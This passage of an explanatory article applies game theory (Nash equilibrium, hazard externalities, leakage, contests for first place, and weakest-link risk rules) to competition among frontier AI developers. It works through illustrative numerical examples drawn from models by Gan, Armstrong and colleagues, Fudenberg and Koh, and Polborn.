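# Shared risks from competing AI developers in Nash equilibrium, and the policies that change it

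## Shared harm and Nash equilibrium

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compete to build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each developer decides for itself how fast to advance, how to divide its computing hardware between uses, and how much effort to put into safety. A developer that goes faster gets most of the profit from doing so, but a disaster that starts with its system would also hurt its rivals and the public.

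Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate how much danger such separate decisions produce and how that compares with what the developers would choose together. Economists have long used the same tools to study pollution and overfishing. Their application to AI is new, and most of the formal papers date from 2025 and 2026 and have not been peer reviewed. The numbers in these papers illustrate mechanisms and are not estimates of real risks.

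### Players, payoffs and best responses

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. Here the players are developers. The payoff is a single number for how well a developer does, usually its expected profit minus its expected losses from a disaster.

Models of AI competition focus on different choices by developers. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose a development speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed), and can change it at any moment. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), developers divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) among serving customers, capability research to build stronger models, and safety research. At full speed, a developer in Gan's baseline puts 50% of its compute into capability research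 and 5% into safety. Safety effort also includes work that depends little on chips, such as testing and planning. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures remain voluntary, so each developer still chooses how much to do.

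A developer's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, each a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. Nash (1950) introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, which proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. The proof does not guarantee that the equilibrium is unique or that the players will like it. Nash remarked that, outside two-player games of pure conflict, different equilibria can leave the players with different payoffs.

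Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe an announcement test, which a set of choices passes if no player would want to reconsider after all players announced their choices at the same moment. They also describe an equilibrium as an agreement that needs no outside enforcement, because keeping to it is in each player's interest as long as the others do. If a pledge between developers fails the test, something other than self-interest has to keep them to it. Equilibrium can still predict behaviour poorly. In many of the experiments they review, people cooperate more than their payoffs alone would justify, although the cooperation tends to be hard to maintain.

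### Harm that falls on others

Economists call an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains that problems arise when prices do not capture the full cost of what people do. For example, a factory that pollutes a river pays for its labour and materials but not for the harm to people downstream.

In that textbook case, the polluter escapes all the damage. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts this with an AI catastrophe, which would hit every player in the race alike. A developer therefore has a selfish reason for some restraint, but no reason to count the damage to everyone else.

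Many models represent this danger as a hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A hazard rate of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of disaster over a year. Gan uses "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that a developer adds and others bear. With three developers of equal weight, each counts only a third of the hazard its own speed creates.

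The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the usual definition of a public good as something non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). National defence is the standard example. A public bad is a harm that reaches everybody in the same way. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* cites carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, since one person's suffering from it does not reduce anyone else's. For a public bad, the equivalent of exclusion is protection. Polio, for example, became partly escapable once there was a vaccine. The models here assume that a developer could not protect itself from a disaster its rival caused.

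*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, treats safety effort as roughly a public good. It argues that a company bears the costs of its safety measures while everyone benefits, so each company has a reason to free-ride, benefiting from the others' effort without matching it. The paper adds that some safety work also advances capabilities or requires advanced capabilities, so a developer that shares it freely may spread the danger along with the protection.

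### Five developers choose a pace

A small example with made-up numbers shows the whole mechanism. Five developers each choose a pace x, and X stands for the total of the five. Each developer's payoff is

12x − x²/2 − 0.1X²

The first term is revenue, 12 for each unit of pace. The second is the developer's own cost of going faster, which rises more steeply as its pace increases. The third is the shared harm, which depends only on the developers' total pace and falls in full on every developer. Doubling the total pace quadruples the harm. The model leaves out any prize for coming first, which would push the pace up further.

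To find a developer's best response, compare what one more small unit of pace brings in with what it costs. The unit adds 12 − x to revenue net of running costs, and it adds 0.2X to the harm that this developer feels. The best pace is where the two are equal:

12 − x = 0.2X

All five developers face the same condition, so they choose the same pace x, and the total is X = 5x. The condition becomes 12 − x = x, which gives x = 6 and X = 30. Each developer then earns 72 − 18 = 54 before harm, loses 0.1 × 900 = 90 to harm, and ends with a payoff of −36.

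At the equilibrium, one more unit of pace gives a developer 6 in benefit and 6 in harm, so it has no reason to speed up or slow down. The same unit also does 6 in harm to each of the other four developers. The developer ignores this externality of 24 when it chooses its pace.

If the five developers choose together to maximise their combined payoff, the gain from one more unit of pace, 12 − x, must equal the added harm to all five, 5 × 0.2X = X. With equal paces, X = 5x, so 12 − x = 5x and the joint optimum is x = 2. Each developer earns 24 − 2 = 22 before harm, loses 10 to it, and keeps 12. An equal split is best because running costs rise more than proportionally with pace, so one fast developer would cost more than several slow ones with the same total pace.

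The joint optimum excludes harm to everyone who does not own a developer. Suppose these outsiders together suffer as much harm as all five developers together. One more unit of pace then adds 2X of harm, so the condition becomes 12 − x = 10x. The social optimum, the pace that maximises everyone's combined payoff, is therefore 12/11, or about 1.09, for each developer.

| Outcome | Pace of each | Total pace | Payoff of each developer | Loss to outsiders | Sum for everyone |
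|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody develops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Social optimum | 1.09 | 5.45 | 9.5 | 14.9 | 32.7 |
| Joint optimum | 2 | 10 | 12 | 50 | 10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 6 | 30 | −36 | 450 | −630 |

An agreement among the developers alone would do a great deal of good here, but they would still move almost twice as fast as is best for everyone. This result assumes that faster progress only harms outsiders. If customers also benefit from it, the socially optimal pace is faster and could in principle exceed the developers' joint optimum. Gan makes the same reservation about the coordinated pace in his model, which omits both consumers' gains and the losses of people outside the industry.

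The top and bottom rows of the table show that all five developers would be better off if nobody had started, with a payoff of 0 instead of −36. But that outcome fails the announcement test. If four developers stayed idle, the fifth would do best at a pace of 10, for a payoff of 60, while each of the others would lose 10 from the harm. The joint optimum also fails the test. If four developers keep to a pace of 2, the fifth does best at about 8.7, which raises its payoff from 12 to about 38.7 and lowers each of the others' from 12 to about −5.8.

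### Leakage

Suppose the five are at equilibrium and one of them, worried about the danger, stops. Each remaining developer then goes a little faster, because a lower total means that the next unit of pace does less damage. The total, which was 30, therefore ends up above the 24 it would have reached if the others had stayed at 6.

The condition for each of the other four developers is still 12 − x = 0.2X, now with X = 4x. This gives x = 12/1.8 ≈ 6.67 and a total of 26.67. One developer cut its pace by 6, but the total fell by only 3.33 because the other four raised their combined pace by 2.67. Leakage, the share of a developer's restraint that its rivals cancel by doing more, is therefore 2.67/6, or about 44%.

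The developer that stopped now has no revenue and suffers harm of 0.1 × 26.67², so its payoff drops from −36 to about −71. It would have dropped to −57.6 even if its rivals had not reacted. Each of the four that kept going rises from −36 to about −13. In this example, one developer's restraint improves the combined payoff of the five from −180 to about −124, but leaves that developer alone worse off.

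The theory of public goods has a closely related result. In the standard model, people who already contribute to a public good give less when others give more. Cornes and Hartley (2003) calculate the size of this effect in *Aggregative Public Good Games*. If ten contributors would each want half of any extra dollar to go to the public good, giving one of them a dollar raises total contributions by only 1/11 of a dollar once all ten have adjusted. With a hundred contributors, the total rises by 1/101 of a dollar.

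Leakage depends on the payoffs, and it can vanish or turn negative. In Gan's model of three developers competing for a commercial prize, how rivals respond when one developer slows down slightly depends on the ratio of the prize to the value each developer keeps without winning it. Rivals speed up if the ratio is below three, keep the same speed if it is exactly three (the baseline), and slow down if it is above three. If the developer slows down a lot, rivals in the baseline case slow down too, but they don't fully match the reduction.

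### Why total pace is enough to solve the game

The algebra is short when the five developers are identical but looks much harder when they differ, because each developer's best pace depends on the other four paces, which depend on it in turn. The problem is simpler than it looks because each developer's payoff in this example depends only on its own pace and the total, not on which rival does what. This makes the example an aggregative game, which Possajennikov (2016) defines as a game where each player's payoff depends on its own choice and on one aggregate common to all players.

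Cornes and Hartley base a method on this feature. They start from a possible total X and ask what pace a developer would choose if that total were an equilibrium, rather than how the developer responds to its rivals. They call the answer the replacement function, because if the developer's own pace were subtracted from the total, its best response to the remainder would be to put exactly that amount back. In the example, the replacement function is 12 − 0.2X, or zero once that turns negative. The five developers' functions add up to 60 − X. In equilibrium, their paces must add up to X, so 60 − X = X, and X = 30.

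The method also shows that there is no second equilibrium. As X rises, the summed replacement functions fall, so they can equal X only once. And developers that differ cause no extra trouble, because their functions still simply add up. Three variations:

- One developer earns 18 per unit of pace, the others 12. The sum is 66 − X and the total is 33. The stronger developer runs at 11.4 and each of the others eases off to 5.4.
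- One developer earns only 5 per unit. Its replacement function reaches zero at a total of 25, and the other four produce 26.67 without it, so it stays out. Cornes and Hartley call that threshold the dropout value.
- One developer earns 15 and another 9, the remaining three 12. The total stays at 30, because only the sum of the five revenue figures matters as long as all five remain active. The counterpart in Cornes and Hartley's own model is the neutrality result, by which moving income between contributors does not change how much of the public good they provide.

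Cornes and Hartley applied the aggregative approach to public goods. Cornes's *Aggregative Environmental Games* later applied it to environmental problems, which are closer to the case of AI developers. The approach fails, at least with a plain sum, when it matters who is ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so two industries with the same total capability can face very different levels of danger. A prize for being first also makes rank matter.

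### Three kinds of game

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, and sometimes it is one. But two other structures lead to similar complaints about competition, and they differ from a prisoner's dilemma in what happens when one developer holds back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player has one choice that is best whatever the others do, but if everyone makes it, they all end up worse off than if no one had. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood ran the first version at the Rand Corporation in January 1950, as Holt and Roth recount, to show that Nash's equilibrium need not predict what people do. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis supervisor, added the story of the two prisoners. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's public-good version, a radio station costs 150 and is worth 100 each to Bob and Sally. If they share the cost, each gains 25. If one pays alone, the payer loses 50 and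 the other gains 100. If neither pays, both get nothing. Each does better by not paying, whether or not the other pays, so neither pays and the station isn't built.

The five developers play this kind of game if each loses 2X instead of 0.1X². An extra unit of pace then adds 2 to a developer's own harm whatever its rivals do, so its best pace is always 10. All five run at 10 and end at −30 each, whereas each would have ended at 2 if all five had run at 2. Leakage is zero, so a developer that stopped would lower the total pace by the full 10, but it would be worse off, at −80.

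The original example, with its squared harm, is the game with leakage, because restraint by some developers makes speed more attractive to the rest. A developer's best response is 10 when the others stand still, about 8.7 when each runs at 2, and 6 when each runs at 6. Limiting the developers to a choice between 2 and 6 would hide this effect. Choosing 6 would then give a higher payoff whether the others chose 2 (34.4 against 12) or 6 (−36 against −45.6), so the game would look like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

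In a coordination game, each player does best by matching the other's choice of restraint or speed. Mutual restraint and mutual speed are both equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a two-player race that becomes different types of game as p, the probability that an unsafe player loses everything, changes. Each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players get 59 each, while a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 5.4. An unsafe player gets 121.6 × (1 − p) against a safe one and 68 × (1 − p) against another unsafe one.

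At p = 0.3, unsafe play yields about 85 against a safe rival and about 48 against an unsafe one. Unsafe play is better in both cases, but two unsafe players do worse than two safe ones, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.7, safe play is better against a safe rival (59 versus about 36), while unsafe play is still better against an unsafe one (about 20 versus 5.4). Mutual safe play and mutual unsafe play are both equilibria for p between about 0.515 and 0.921, and above that range only mutual safe play is. These thresholds are not a reliable guide for AI, because a disaster in this race ruins the unsafe player but doesn't change a safe rival's payoff.

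Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern where the danger is shared. In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and it becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk both can be equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is. If a rival is racing, a firm that pauses loses profit and removes little or none of the danger. If the rival is holding back, a firm that races would create the danger itself and risk a stream of profits that both could otherwise keep.

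*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) is much more pessimistic. It presents acceleration by everyone as the only Nash equilibrium in AI, even though all would prefer coordinated restraint. It adds that fear of falling behind increases the pressure to accelerate, because that loss seems certain and immediate while catastrophe seems distant. The claim holds only if a developer benefits from accelerating even when every rival holds back. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that it does benefit when the shared danger is small, but that the claim weakens as the danger grows. The disagreement therefore depends on two quantities that nobody has measured well: how much a developer gains by accelerating while its rivals hold back, and how much its own speed adds to the chance of catastrophe.

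## Why the contest for first place adds speed

The five-developer example leaves out any prize for coming first. Such a prize creates a contest incentive, which is another reason to hurry, because a developer that speeds up can take the prize from someone else. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which this incentive is the only reason to take risks. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute circulated the paper as a technical report, and *AI & Society* published it in 2016.

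### Cutting safety to stay ahead

In this model, several developers race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability c, its speed without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a developer that wins with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. For a developer, the only disadvantage of precautions is that they lower its score.

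A disaster gives every developer a payoff of 0, and a successful winner gets 1. When a rival succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how bad a rival's win is for the losers. At e = 0 a developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and give the example of e = 0.4, where a rival's win is 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity does not require hostility, and they point out that it can be low simply because coming first brings little advantage.

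Suppose that all developers know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next developer by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Overtaking therefore gives the follower at most s − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader's payoff from winning equals its safety level, s, so it chooses the highest s that doesn't make it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. That level is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

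With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. To overtake, the follower would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it a payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by letting the leader win (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Its payoff would then also be just under 0.4, more than the 0.36 it would get by staying behind.

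If both developers had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, and their payoffs would have been 1 and 0.6. Competition halves these to 0.5 and 0.3. A lead of 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster to 75%, and a lead of 0.4 would reduce it to zero.

The formula gives the safest equilibrium, but there are less safe ones. A follower that expects to lose gives up nothing by abandoning its precautions. If it does, the leader has to cut its safety level to about 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

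Armstrong and colleagues also average the danger over many possible races. They draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, so a higher μ makes capability matter more to the result and skimping on safety matter less. With two developers and μ = 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% at full enmity and about 35% when enmity (e) is 0.4. At full enmity with μ = 5, it is about 19%. As μ approaches zero, the developers take no precautions. The danger rises with enmity and falls as capability becomes more important. It also depends on how many developers compete and what they know about each other.

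If enmity were zero, every developer would get the same payoff whoever won, and all would choose full safety, as would a developer without rivals. All the danger in this model therefore comes from the contest, whereas in the five-developer example it came from the hazard externality. Real developers face both the contest and the externality, and the smallest lead rarely decides the whole outcome of a real race.

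### Decisiveness

A lead is worth more the more it raises the chance of winning. Economists describe this with a contest function, which turns the contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. *Contest Functions*, by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, explains one way to derive such functions, which assumes that each contestant's performance is its effort plus some luck and that the best performance wins. A contest's decisiveness is the degree to which effort, rather than luck, determines the winner. It ranges from near-lotteries, where effort hardly matters, to contests like the one modeled by Armstrong and colleagues, where the contestant with the greatest effort almost certainly wins.

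*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) showed that mutual restraint can be an equilibrium if each side's chance of winning depends on the difference between their efforts, but not if it depends on the ratio. Under the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to a rival that makes any, so if both sides were idle, each would have a reason to start. Under the difference form, the weaker side keeps some chance of winning.

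In Hirshleifer's example of the difference form, two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. He sets the contest's decisiveness so that a first unit of effort would raise a side's chance of winning by about one percentage point. That gain is worth no more than the effort costs, so neither side starts and each has an even chance of the prize. They would fight if the contest were more decisive or the prize larger. Hirshleifer thought the difference form suited conflicts with refuges, imperfect information and tired victors, where the loser need not lose everything. The AI market may resemble such a conflict if customers can switch to a better model that arrives later.

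The five-developer example shows what such a prize does when there is also a shared harm. Add a prize worth 100, and let each unit of pace by which one developer exceeds another multiply its odds against that rival by about 1.28. When all five are level, one more unit of pace then raises a developer's chance of winning by about four percentage points, which is worth 4. The condition for the best pace, which was 12 − x = x, becomes

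12 − x + 4 = x

The equilibrium pace rises from 6 to 8. The extra speed leaves each developer's chance of winning at one fifth but raises the harm to each from 90 to 160. Including its expected prize of 20, each developer ends with −76. If a lottery had awarded the same prize, each would have stayed at a pace of 6 and ended with −16. The joint optimum stays at a pace of 2, because the five together win only one prize however fast they go. Halving the decisiveness would halve the contest incentive and lower the equilibrium pace to 7.

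### Compute, hazard and the prize in Gan's model

Gan combines the contest incentive and the hazard externality in a model of AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each of the three developers chooses only the share x of its compute that goes to capability research, and keeps that share for the whole period. The share for safety is fixed at 5%.

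Each developer's compute doubles every six months. Research has diminishing returns, so four times as much research compute only doubles the pace. On the other hand, stronger models help with research, which makes it ten times as productive by the end of the period. With x = 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the last three cover half of the capability gain. For any other share, its length T in months follows from

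2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50%/x)

Halving the research share to 25% delays the end by only about four months, from 18 months to about 22, because a slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each level.

The hazard rate has two sources. Having a model of a given capability in use is dangerous for as long as it lasts, which Gan calls state hazard. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows adds step hazard, which grows with the speed of progress. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

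hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × exp(−S)

Here exp is the exponential function. Knowledge accumulates at a steady rate, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard rate added up over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to H = 1.39.

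Delay lets knowledge build up, but it also lengthens exposure to dangerous models. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. When every developer puts 50% into capability research, an extra month lowers cumulative hazard by about 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure, so V is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. If all three developers took that extra month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 73%.

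The prize is commercial leadership. A developer that reaches the end of the takeoff period after T months wins it with probability

p = exp(−κT) / (the sum of exp(−κT) over all developers)

This exponential version of Hirshleifer's difference form is called a logit contest. Only the differences between arrival dates matter, so if everyone arrived a month later, nobody's chances would change. The decisiveness κ (kappa) is 0.075 per month in the baseline, so a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third when all three are level.

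Each developer maximises the product of three terms:

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first term is the probability that no catastrophe happens. H is now the hazard of the whole industry, and each of the three developers contributes a third of it when they move at the same speed. The second term discounts later arrival at a rate r, set at 0.25% a month. The last term is what the developer can expect to own at the end. It equals a value B, which the developer keeps whether or not it leads, plus the prize Π (capital pi) times its chance of winning that prize. In the baseline, the prize is worth three times B.

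### The condition for racing

Suppose one of three evenly matched developers could arrive a month earlier. It would gain 0.25% from discounting alone. Its chance of winning the prize would also rise from 33.3% to about 35%. Since the prize is worth 3B, those extra 1.67 percentage points would add 0.05B to a payoff of 2B, a gain of 2.5%. In total, saving a month would raise the developer's payoff by 2.75%.

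Arriving earlier lowers the chance of survival. If all three developers arrived a month earlier, cumulative hazard would rise by V, but if only one did, it would rise by only V/3. A developer has no reason to change its speed when V/3 equals 2.75%, so V is 8.25%.

The same steps work for any number of developers N. At equal speed, each wins with probability 1/N. Arriving a month earlier raises that probability by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N), which increases the payoff by a proportion κ(N − 1)π/N, where π (lower-case pi) is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own at the end. The condition is therefore

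V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- V is the cut in cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would bring if every developer took it.
- N is the number of developers, three in the baseline.
- r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- κ is the decisiveness of the contest, 0.075 or 7.5% per month.
- π is Π/(Π + NB), which is 0.5 in the baseline.

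The right-hand side is the hurdle, the least hazard that another month of delay must remove for a developer to accept it. In the baseline the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%, which Gan rounds to 8.3% a month. Without the contest, κ is zero and the hurdle drops to Nr, or 0.75%. That is still three times the discount rate, because each developer weighs its whole gain from arriving sooner against only a third of V.

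If a common rule sets one research share for all three developers, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%. The rule delays them all equally, so each has the same odds of winning the prize as before, and together they weigh the full reduction in hazard against what they lose by waiting. By this measure, a racing developer requires 33 times as much safety to accept a month's delay as the three would if they decided together.

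The condition identifies a stable choice only if the value of a month rises with the research share. In that case, developers keep speeding up until waiting would reduce the hazard enough to meet their hurdle, and a higher hurdle means a faster race. This holds in Gan's baseline, but not for every set of inputs.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest

Gan calculates the outcome with both the hazard externality and the contest for first place, with each one alone, and with neither. He removes the externality but keeps the contest by making every developer count the full hazard that its own research adds. The formula for T gives a duration of about 37 months for that case.

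| Forces at work | Hurdle per month of delay | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest alone | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality alone | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

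A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% under racing to 6%, a gap of 69 percentage points. The contest for first place accounts for 65% of this gap, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the contest and the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the probability to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap, and removing the externality then lowers it to 6%. Removing the externality first lowers the probability to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap.

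The order in which the two forces are removed affects how much of the increase is attributed to each, because the forces multiply each other. Alone, the contest adds 2.5 percentage points to the hurdle of 0.25%, and the hazard externality adds 0.5. Together they add 8. The remaining 5 points arise only when both are present, because a developer that counts a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction to offset any private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize. Removing either force eliminates these 5 points, so they are attributed to whichever force is removed first.

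The 91% is the gain from making the prize independent of speed while developers still ignore the harm to others. The gain is 39% if something has already made them count that harm, so quoting the 91% alone as the contest's contribution would be misleading. In the baseline, either removing the contest or making developers count the harm would do much good on its own, but removing the contest would do more.

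### Where the numbers come from

Gan's takeoff period of 18 months, 75% probability at full speed and three companies come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The paper offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says that the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe are highly uncertain. Gan also used the paper's guess that a system of risk caps could reduce the 75% to about 40%. From this he worked out how quickly safety knowledge builds up.

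Gan also assumed the racing speed, with racing developers spending 50% of their compute on capability research, and then chose the decisiveness that makes this an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be to explain such a race, if delay is as valuable as assumed. It does not predict that developers will race at this speed. Discounting and the hazard externality justify a hurdle of only 0.75%, so the contest has to supply the other 7.5 percentage points. Gan did not derive that figure from data on what a head start is worth to an AI developer.

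The outcome is very sensitive to decisiveness. If decisiveness is halved, developers spend 8% on capability research, the takeoff period lasts about 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If it is doubled, they spend 95%, the most that the fixed safety share allows, and the probability of catastrophe is 81%.

If the danger is lower, the contest is less clearly the main cause. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. An extra month is worth only 1.7% instead of 8.3%, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. Under the racing condition, a year's head start would need to multiply a developer's odds by only about 1.1 instead of 2.5. Removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap, removing it second closes 20%, and the average is 44%. On that average, the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

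Below a full-speed probability of about 11.8%, developers would race even without a contest for first place. At 10%, for example, a month of delay at the assumed racing speed removes only 0.63% of hazard, less than the 0.75% hurdle developers would face without a prize. They would therefore go faster than assumed even if a lottery decided who led the market. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher because general estimates also cover less dangerous paths.

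With some other inputs, there is no equilibrium at the assumed speed of 50%. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no level of decisiveness makes 50% a best response. The same total danger is then concentrated in fewer months, so getting through them quickly avoids more exposure, and the value of a month starts to fall as research rises. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals all chose 50% would do better by slowing almost to a stop or by going as fast as possible. Developers can still race when takeoffs are short. When Gan keeps decisiveness at its baseline value, they race at the 95% limit in takeoffs of nine or twelve months.

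The case for delay depends on safety knowledge growing with time. Otherwise, an extra month would only prolong exposure to the danger, and V would be negative. Developers would then not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. The long delay under the common rule also depends on compute continuing to double every six months for almost six years. By the end, a developer that spends 0.06% of its compute on capability research has over three times as much research compute as a racing developer had at the start. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period.

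Gan's model fixes safety effort because serving customers brings developers no revenue in it. If developers could choose their safety effort, they would move all the compute used to serve customers into safety. Armstrong and colleagues make the opposite simplification and let developers choose only their safety effort. Neither model describes a developer that chooses both its research and its safety effort while also earning money from customers. Gan's developers also choose their research share only once, so they cannot slow down after seeing a rival do so, or speed up when they find they are behind.

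## How separate choices combine into one risk, and what another developer changes

Gan's baseline model has three developers. They would race more slowly if there were two and faster if there were four. In Polborn's (2025) *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, by contrast, two competitors are usually the most dangerous number, and each additional one makes them all somewhat more careful. The models disagree largely because they combine individual choices into one risk differently.

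### Four rules

Models of AI competition use four main rules:

- **Risks add up.** In the five-developer example, the harm depends on the total pace. In Gan's model, each developer adds its own hazard to that of the industry.
- **Only the most reckless choice counts.** Polborn uses this rule.
- **Only the winner's safety counts.** In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the losers stop when somebody wins, so their shortcuts hurt nobody.
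- **Only the most advanced system counts.** Fudenberg and Koh use this rule, under which a firm that is behind adds no danger until it catches up.

Suppose developer A's system has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, B's has 10% and C's has 30%. A fourth developer, D, then joins with a system as risky as B's. Even if A, B and C change nothing, the rules give very different results for the combined risk.

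| Rule | Danger with A, B and C | Danger after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| Risks add up (independent failures) | 40% | 46% |
| Most reckless choice | 30% | 30% |
| Winner's safety (equal chances of winning) | 15% | 14% |
| Most advanced system (B leads) | 10% | 10% |

The rule also determines which developers can reduce the danger. If A eliminated its risk, the danger would fall from 40% to 37% where risks add up. It would stay at 30% where only the most reckless choice counts, because only C could reduce it.

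Risks add up when each system can fail for its own reasons, but when one unknown fact decides the outcome for everybody, the total risk depends only on the most reckless choice. Polborn's opening example of the second case is the fear among scientists in 1942 that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. If some yield would have done that, it was the same for every country, so several smaller bombs would not have added to the danger of the largest one.

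A newcomer also changes how the other developers behave, which the table leaves out. This second effect is where the models differ most.

### The weakest link

Economists first studied such rules for public goods. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) compared the usual assumption that contributions add up with two alternatives. Under a weakest-link rule everybody gets the smallest contribution, and under a best-shot rule everybody gets the largest. Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* recounts Hirshleifer's example of a low-lying island where each inhabitant builds a dyke along part of the coast. The sea floods the whole island as soon as it rises above the lowest dyke.

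Hirshleifer found that people fall short of the ideal amount by much less under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together. An islander cannot rely on a neighbour's high dyke, because the water would come in over his own. Brooks gives a two-player version in which contributing costs 1, and each player receives 2 only if both contribute. It has two equilibria, one in which both contribute and each nets 1, and one in which neither contributes and each gets 0. This is a coordination game, whereas the radio station that Bob and Sally fail to build is a prisoner's dilemma.

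Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when a group's members are identical and their efforts add up, adding members leaves total effort in equilibrium unchanged but raises the ideal total, so the shortfall widens. Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium is also the social optimum at any group size. But if members differ in how burdensome they find effort, larger groups are less reliable because they are more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome.

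Hirshleifer's optimism depends on people finding the best equilibrium, and weakest-link games have many. In the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), people who chose in turn behaved much as the theory predicts, while those who chose simultaneously moved only partway toward the predicted outcome. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, show that even the best equilibrium is inefficient when people know only their own costs. The weakest link also determines everyone's outcome only if nobody can protect themselves separately, and Brooks objects that a nervous inhabitant of the island could build a wall around his own land.

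### The most reckless developer sets the risk

Polborn adds a contest to the weakest-link problem. Each developer chooses x, how loosely it restricts its AI. A looser system is stronger, but at some critical level, which nobody knows in advance, it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends only on the highest x. If no catastrophe happens, a developer wins a prize with probability

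x^α / (the sum of x^α over all developers)

This is the ratio form of contest that Hirshleifer later compared with the difference form. When the decisiveness α is 3, a developer whose x is 10% above its only rival's has odds of winning of about 1.33 to 1. Each developer's payoff is −1 in a catastrophe, 0 if it survives without the prize, and v if it wins. So v is the value of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe, and it can differ between developers.

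A developer that is more careful than its most reckless rival can loosen its restrictions to that rival's level without making a catastrophe more likely. Doing so raises its chance of winning, so it will loosen them even if it values winning only a little. Therefore, in every equilibrium in which developers do not randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction.

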